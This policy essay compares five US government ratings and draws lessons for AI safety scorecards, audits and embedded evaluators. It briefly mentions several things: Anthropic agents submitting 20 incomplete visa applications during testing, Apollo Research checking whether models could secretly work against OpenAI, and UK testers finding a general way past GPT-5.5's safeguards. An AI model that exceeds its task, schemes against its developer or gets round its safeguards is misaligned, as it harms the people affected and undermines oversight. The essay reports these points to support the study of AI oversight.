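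The rule limits waivers, but officials still decide whether a country has improved. In 2015 the State Department moved Malaysia up from Tier 3 to the watch list while the administration was negotiating a trade agreement with it. Congress had just restricted fast approval of trade deals with Tier 3 countries. Reuters reported that the department's senior diplomats had overruled its trafficking experts on Malaysia and several other countries. The department denied that politics had influenced the rankings, and senators from both parties questioned officials about it.

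The tiers have outlasted several changes of president. The 2025 edition still came out, though about three months late. The law makes a missed report easy to notice, and anti-trafficking groups and their supporters in Congress watch for one.

The comparison with AI is weaker here than it looks, because the tiers mostly shame foreign governments, which have no voters in any congressional district. Many leading AI developers, by contrast, are American companies that lobby Congress.

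### The five ratings compared

| | Technology scorecard | Energy Star | College ratings | Hospital stars | Trafficking tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | None for the scorecard itself | Law since 2005 | None | Law requires the data; regulation covers the stars | Law since 2000 |
| **Owner** | House subcommittee, then one member | EPA, now the Energy Department | Education Department | CMS | State Department |
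| **Who gains** | Congress, agency technology chiefs | Makers of efficient products, builders, buyers | Applicants | Patients, highly rated hospitals | Victims, campaigners |
| **Who is shamed** | Federal agencies | Nobody directly | Low-rated colleges | Low-rated hospitals | Foreign governments |
| **Form** | Letter grade and component grades | Label | Planned bands, then data only | Stars and data | Tier and written report |
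| **Notice before publication** | Questions to agencies in 2023 | Makers apply for the label | Draft plan only | Private preview | Public watch list |
| **Automatic rule** | Lower grade for the wrong reporting line | Efficiency thresholds | None | Limit on stars for poor safety | Downgrade after two years |
| **Outcome** | Hearings ended in 2023, no edition since September 2024 | Funded after two attempts to end it | Dropped in 2015, data still published | Delayed three months, still published | Still published, 2025 edition late |

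Whether a rating survived corresponds most closely to whether it had a basis in law. All three surviving ratings rest on a law, though for the hospital stars the law covers only the underlying data. The technology scorecard, the college ratings and PART had no such basis.

A law still isn't enough if nobody enforces it. Federal law requires OMB to review agencies' technology spending every year, but OMB has stopped doing some of these reviews, citing a lack of resources, according to MeriTalk's *GAO: Weak Oversight Jeopardizes Federal IT Investments*. A law requiring AI grades should set a publication deadline and require someone outside the rating organization to report any missed deadline.

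Having Congress issue the grades solved PART's problem, because members are more likely to use grades they have issued themselves. But it did much less to help the scorecard survive than supporters might hope, because the scorecard then depended on whoever chaired the subcommittee. Congress could have kept the hearings and required GAO, which serves both parties, to publish the grades. This would have been a fairly small change, since GAO already did much of the analysis.

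The cases also partly support Fung and colleagues' argument about organised beneficiaries. Energy Star had the best-organised supporters and recovered its funding from a hostile administration. The college ratings had hardly any supporters and were defeated by organised opposition. But the hospital stars survived opposition that was at least as strong, so a rating can sometimes survive without a powerful lobby. For AI, the likeliest supporters are highly graded developers, insurers and businesses that buy AI systems. A rater that relied on the support of highly graded developers would have to resist grading them too generously.

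All five designs offered some form of praise, such as an A, five stars or Tier 1, so praise alone can't explain why some survived. Praise seems to help a design survive when the praised organisation can make money from it. A manufacturer can print the Energy Star label on a box to attract buyers, but a federal agency with a good grade gets only a friendlier hearing.

Giving organisations a private preview of their ratings can backfire politically. Hospitals used theirs to find out which of them would rate poorly and to organise against the star ratings before patients had seen them. Abandoning previews would still be a mistake, because they let organisations correct errors, as AI developers did when they received provisional scores from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A rater could keep the preview short and announce the publication date in advance, so that any delay would be public.

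Automatic rules seem to help keep a rating honest more than they help it survive. The trafficking report had lasted eight years before Congress added the downgrade rule. An AI rater could adopt a similar rule, for example by lowering the grade of any developer that missed the same safety commitment two years running, unless the rater published a reason for an exception. Such a rule would have put more pressure on companies that weakened their pledges than the AI Safety Index did, but companies would probably respond by promising less.

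Data are much easier to defend than grades. The College Scorecard continued after the ratings were dropped. OMB retired a federal dashboard of technology projects in 2026, but its data remain public, according to FedScoop's *CIOs often underestimated investment risks on IT dashboard, GAO says*. But the data can be wrong. GAO checked 53 of the risk ratings that agencies had given their own projects and found more risk than the agency had reported in 24 of them. If a government closed the first rater of AI developers, another organisation could resume the grading from a public archive of the developers' frameworks, test results and audit reports, provided that somebody had checked the records.

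### Why five cases can't settle the causes

Someone could easily read too much into the match between laws and survival. Suppose that a feature had nothing to do with survival, and a coin toss decided whether each rating had it. The chance that it would be present in all three survivors and absent in both of the others is $1/2^5$, or about 3%. With seven such features to choose from, and independent tosses, the chance that at least one would fit perfectly is

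$$1 - \left(\frac{31}{32}\right)^7 \approx 20\%.$$

The finding about laws is more credible than that figure suggests, because Lewis had already found the same pattern among more than 400 agencies. The findings about private notice and automatic rules each rest on one or two cases and have no such support.

The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. Energy Star has a law, organised supporters and no obvious victims, so nobody can tell which of these saved it. The law may even be a result of Energy Star's support rather than a cause of its survival, since Congress is more likely to write a law for a rating that is already popular, as Energy Star was by 2005. All five ratings are well known, and ratings that failed quietly, or that officials never dared to propose, might lead to different conclusions.

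Comparing more ratings, not just the famous ones, would help. A researcher could list every public rating that US federal agencies started after 1990, record how each was designed in its first year, and use Lewis's methods to see which ones lasted.

### What research on legislators adds

Experiments on legislators could separate causes that are hard to tell apart in historical cases. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes one about AI policy. Working with an AI think tank, the researchers emailed more than 7,000 US state legislators and chose at random whether each email told a story, offered expert information or only introduced the organisation. They recorded whether legislators clicked on links or registered for a webinar. Stories and expert information increased interest by similar amounts. A scorecard may therefore interest legislators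 more if it explains what happened at one company as well as listing its grades. But clicks are weak evidence of how legislators would vote, and the experiment didn't compare different kinds of oversight.

Surveys show that politicians of both parties are open to regulating AI. *Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI* compares surveys from 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT became widely known. Most of the officials supported government oversight. Democrats supported it more consistently, but Republican support rose to a majority between the two surveys. However, local officials don't decide whether a federal rating survives, and these officials answered before AI companies had spent heavily on lobbying.

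Neither project tested which rating a legislator would defend. A better experiment would show legislators or their staff pairs of invented AI ratings that differ at random in who issues them, whether a law requires them, whether companies see their grades before publication, and whether a bad grade carries a penalty. Participants would choose which rating they would fund. Half could first read a complaint from a company in their district, because support that disappears after such a complaint wouldn't have saved the college ratings.

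## The politics AI scorecards face now

AI scorecards have met less political resistance than hospital stars or college ratings, probably because few people with power over developers use them. The closest thing to official use seems to be a blog post by a computing centre at the United Nations University. The centre, which has no authority over any developer, summarised the 2024 AI Safety Index and called the results "brutal".

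### What officials and investors cite instead

In December 2025, four US senators, two from each party, asked eight AI companies for better and more regular safety disclosures. They compared companies' reports about their own models to nutrition labels, in letters quoted in an announcement from Senator Katie Britt's office, *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025). The announcement doesn't mention a scorecard.

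Investors have had similar priorities. SHARE, a Canadian shareholder group, used its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026) to urge Alphabet's investors to vote for formal board oversight of AI. It cited lawsuits, fines, an investor survey and government guidance, and criticised Google for dropping a promise about weapons and surveillance. It didn't cite the Index, although the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had been grading Google DeepMind's governance for over a year.

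State attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 about the attack on Hugging Face. Their letter, released by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), drew on news stories and Hugging Face's technical report. A prosecutor needs to know what happened and which duty a company may have broken, and an overall safety grade of C doesn't help establish either.

A close reading of a company's safety framework can help officials. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks AI companies' promises, claimed that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The state attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the law but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. SaferAI reads frameworks just as closely, so its individual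 scores may be more useful to officials than its ranking.

### Pressure on raters and critics

OpenAI has taken more notice of its critics than most officials have. In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, it subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News. The recipients reportedly included FLI and The Midas Project.

OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the opposition to its restructuring. That was a fair question, since Musk had once funded FLI, and Encode, which was also subpoenaed, had filed a brief supporting his attempt to block the restructuring. But Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said OpenAI also asked about its contacts with journalists and congressional offices, and that insurers then refused to cover his organisation. FLI can afford lawyers, but a rater with one or two staff might decide that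 grading OpenAI isn't worth the trouble.

Both sides are also spending heavily on elections and advertising. Leading the Future, a political fundraising group, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, and FLI announced its own campaign the same month. FLI is therefore on the same side of a political fight as Anthropic, the company it ranks first. There is no sign that this affected a grade, but it gives legislators on the other side an easy reason to dismiss the Index.

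Attempts to override state AI laws threaten the evidence that raters use. A 2025 budget bill would have banned states from enforcing such laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban. In December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. The administration argued that 50 different sets of rules would hold back American companies, particularly small ones. If California's SB 53 were overridden, developers could stop publishing their frameworks.

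The US AI Safety Institute shows how easily a government can change a public tester's purpose. The institute began in 2023 without a law establishing it. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) described an agreement under which OpenAI and Anthropic would let the institute test their models before and after release. A bill from Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young would have given the institute a legal basis. The Senate Commerce Committee published letters of support from technology companies and advocacy groups, but the bill didn't pass.

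In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that regulation under the guise of national security had limited innovators for too long, and told the centre to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to guard against burdensome foreign rules. He did not need a vote in Congress to make these changes. The agency survived by Lewis's definition, and it kept testing models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's continuing work with both governments.

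### Why a high grade doesn't protect a company

Anthropic leads the Index, but on 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. That label would also keep military contractors from using Anthropic's models in their defence work. The dispute was over a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had refused to allow the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

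The Pentagon said it needed to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose, and that the law already limited domestic surveillance. It also argued that a supplier shouldn't decide which military operations could go ahead. A government can reasonably refuse to buy on Anthropic's terms, but restricting the company's business with others is much harder to justify. In March a federal judge in California blocked the measures as probable retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

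The Future of Life Institute reported that its reviewers saw the industry's turn to military work as an emerging harm, so they would presumably count Anthropic's refusal in its favour. A company could therefore raise its grade and lose a government contract through the same decision.

Export controls imposed in June led Anthropic to temporarily disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, shortly before FLI ranked the company first again. Export controls are usually meant to keep militarily useful technology from foreign rivals. Given how well Mythos could hack, there was an obvious security case for caution, even if Anthropic was right that the government went too far. The Index grades how well a developer manages its models, but a dangerous model is still useful to a spy even if its developer is careful.

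### The White House Accord

A bad grade hasn't hurt a company's standing in Washington much either. On 29 September 2026 SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence alongside Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The signatories included the highest-graded company and one with an F, and both made the same promises.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page agreement with four layers of checks. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team will make sure the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will assess these controls, and an independent committee of the company's board will oversee everything. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding".

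Business Standard's *US AI accord* mentions the auditor's reports to the board committee but no duty to publish them. The accord doesn't set a common testing method or create a government-appointed auditor. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards themselves.

Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may do the audits, what independence means, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to check them, or limit the audit to areas where it expected to do well. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter rules about who is qualified, but the gap she describes is real. Readers would learn very little from a scorecard that gave each signatory a point for having an auditor.

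The accord now has deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January. An auditor hired at the deadline would have a month before that review. Brundage and colleagues think even their lowest level of audit takes weeks to a few months, so some committees may meet before their auditor has learned much.

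The government may eventually ask AI developers for more information. Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's new AI task force, said in October that Americans wanted to know the government was the "cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) says the task force is considering compulsory incident reports, partly because Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. The task force's recommendations are due around 1 February 2027. Incident reports would help outside raters only if they were public.

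### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised something more ambitious than the accord. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly said his company would do the same.

Anthropic has gone further in keeping the promise. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported in October that six METR staff had company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material, or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI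 were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

METR has shown some independence from the companies it reviews. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report on the risks of automating AI research didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey that provided little evidence. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, though its *Featured Research* discloses that companies have provided access and free use of their models.

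Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker terms. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical risks, needs approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation, and that the two already run a joint business group. Accenture would therefore fail a standard that a group of evaluators proposed in an open letter, which is that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses.

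OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that their access fell well short of Altman's pledge:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions | Six people for four months; restrictions on using what employees say |
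| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error | A narrower study than METR proposed; a second one isn't settled |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

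According to Mowshowitz, none of these projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which is what a rater most needs to know. Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, which is a useful protection.

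Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Two of them told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) or wrote publicly that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but evaluators who rely on interviews have a problem if staff believe that speaking candidly could get them fired.

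Even full access wouldn't settle everything. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the test's specific settings. Access to records can help evaluators establish what a company did, even if they can't predict what its models will do.

### A report card on a signed agreement

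The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), published in October, grades one company against promises it made a year earlier to California Attorney General Rob Bonta. Their *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set the terms under which OpenAI could restructure while its non-profit kept control of the new for-profit company.

It probably comes from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations. It refers to a letter its writers sent Bonta in May 2026, and EyesOnOpenAI (2026) announced such a letter that month. The coalition wants Bonta to revisit the agreement, so like FLI it both rates and campaigns.

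A signed agreement gives a rater much firmer criteria than a general idea of good practice. For example, OpenAI had a year to appoint a non-profit director who didn't also sit on the for-profit's board. It met the deadline by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September. The report card concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements but not their intent, because nine of the non-profit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. OpenAI could fairly reply that it did what it agreed to do.

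The safety section shows the limits of this approach. It criticises OpenAI for dropping references to safety from its mission statement and dissolving safety teams. These may be good reasons for concern, but they aren't clear breaches of the agreement. The relevant duty is to give the board's safety committee enough staff and resources, which outsiders can't easily check.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a separate coalition, reviewed 20 concessions that OpenAI had made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It considers the most important one to be the requirement that directors think only of OpenAI's mission when they make safety decisions. A rater would need board records, and probably interviews, to judge whether directors do this. An attorney general is much better placed to get that evidence, and could also act on a breach. The report card's power therefore depends on how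 much interest an elected official takes in it.

### Weak points of each kind of scorecard

The American ratings that survived had a legal basis, and organised supporters helped at least one of them. No AI rating has both yet, though Illinois's audits may come close.

| Kind of rating | Money | Evidence | Legal basis | Likely allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, such as the AI Safety Index | Donors | Mostly company documents and a voluntary survey | None | Safety campaigners |
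| Written criteria, such as SaferAI's | Outside funders | Published frameworks | None for the scores; state laws require many of the documents | Officials and lawyers, if they start using it |
| Tests of released models, such as Gray Swan's | A private firm | Models it can test directly | None | Business customers, developers that do well |
| Evaluators inside a company | Developers or the evaluators' own funds | Internal records, by permission | Contracts and voluntary promises | Developers that want to look open, the White House for now |
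| Compulsory audits in Illinois | Developers | Records that the law entitles auditors to see | State law | Audit firms, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Government testers | Public budgets | Models that developers agree to share | Mostly voluntary agreements | Security agencies, depending on the government |
| The OpenAI Report Card | A coalition of non-profits | Public and court records | The agreement it grades, but not the grading | Labour and civic groups |

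No minister can abolish the Index, but officials can ignore it without consequence. FLI could make it harder to ignore by publishing findings that match developers' legal duties, such as a list of framework changes for which a developer gave no reason. Mistral told Axios that letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, a political argument against the Index that may appeal to governments.

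SaferAI has more to lose if Congress or the courts override state laws, because those laws guarantee that it has material to score. Such a decision would also put Illinois's audits at risk.

Government testing depends on the goodwill of both the government and the developer. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, experts needed six hours to find a general method for getting past its safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A government that wanted to keep good relations with OpenAI could choose not to press for more testing, and the public would have to take the company's word that the fix worked.

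Audits may attract the strongest lobby. Firms such as Desai's would earn money from them every year, much as manufacturers profit from Energy Star, so they have good reason to resist repeal. They would also want to keep their clients, so they might push harder for audits to continue than for audits to be rigorous.

Gray Swan's tests have potential allies too, because developers can advertise good results. OpenAI might defend the benchmark on cheating, at least until a competitor scores better.

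The accord's deadlines would let any of these raters easily publish a table of the six signatories in February 2027. It would list each company's auditor, the auditor's other business with the company, what the auditor may examine, and whether the public will see the findings. The table wouldn't need weights or a grade, and a legislator could use it to ask a company why an entry was blank.
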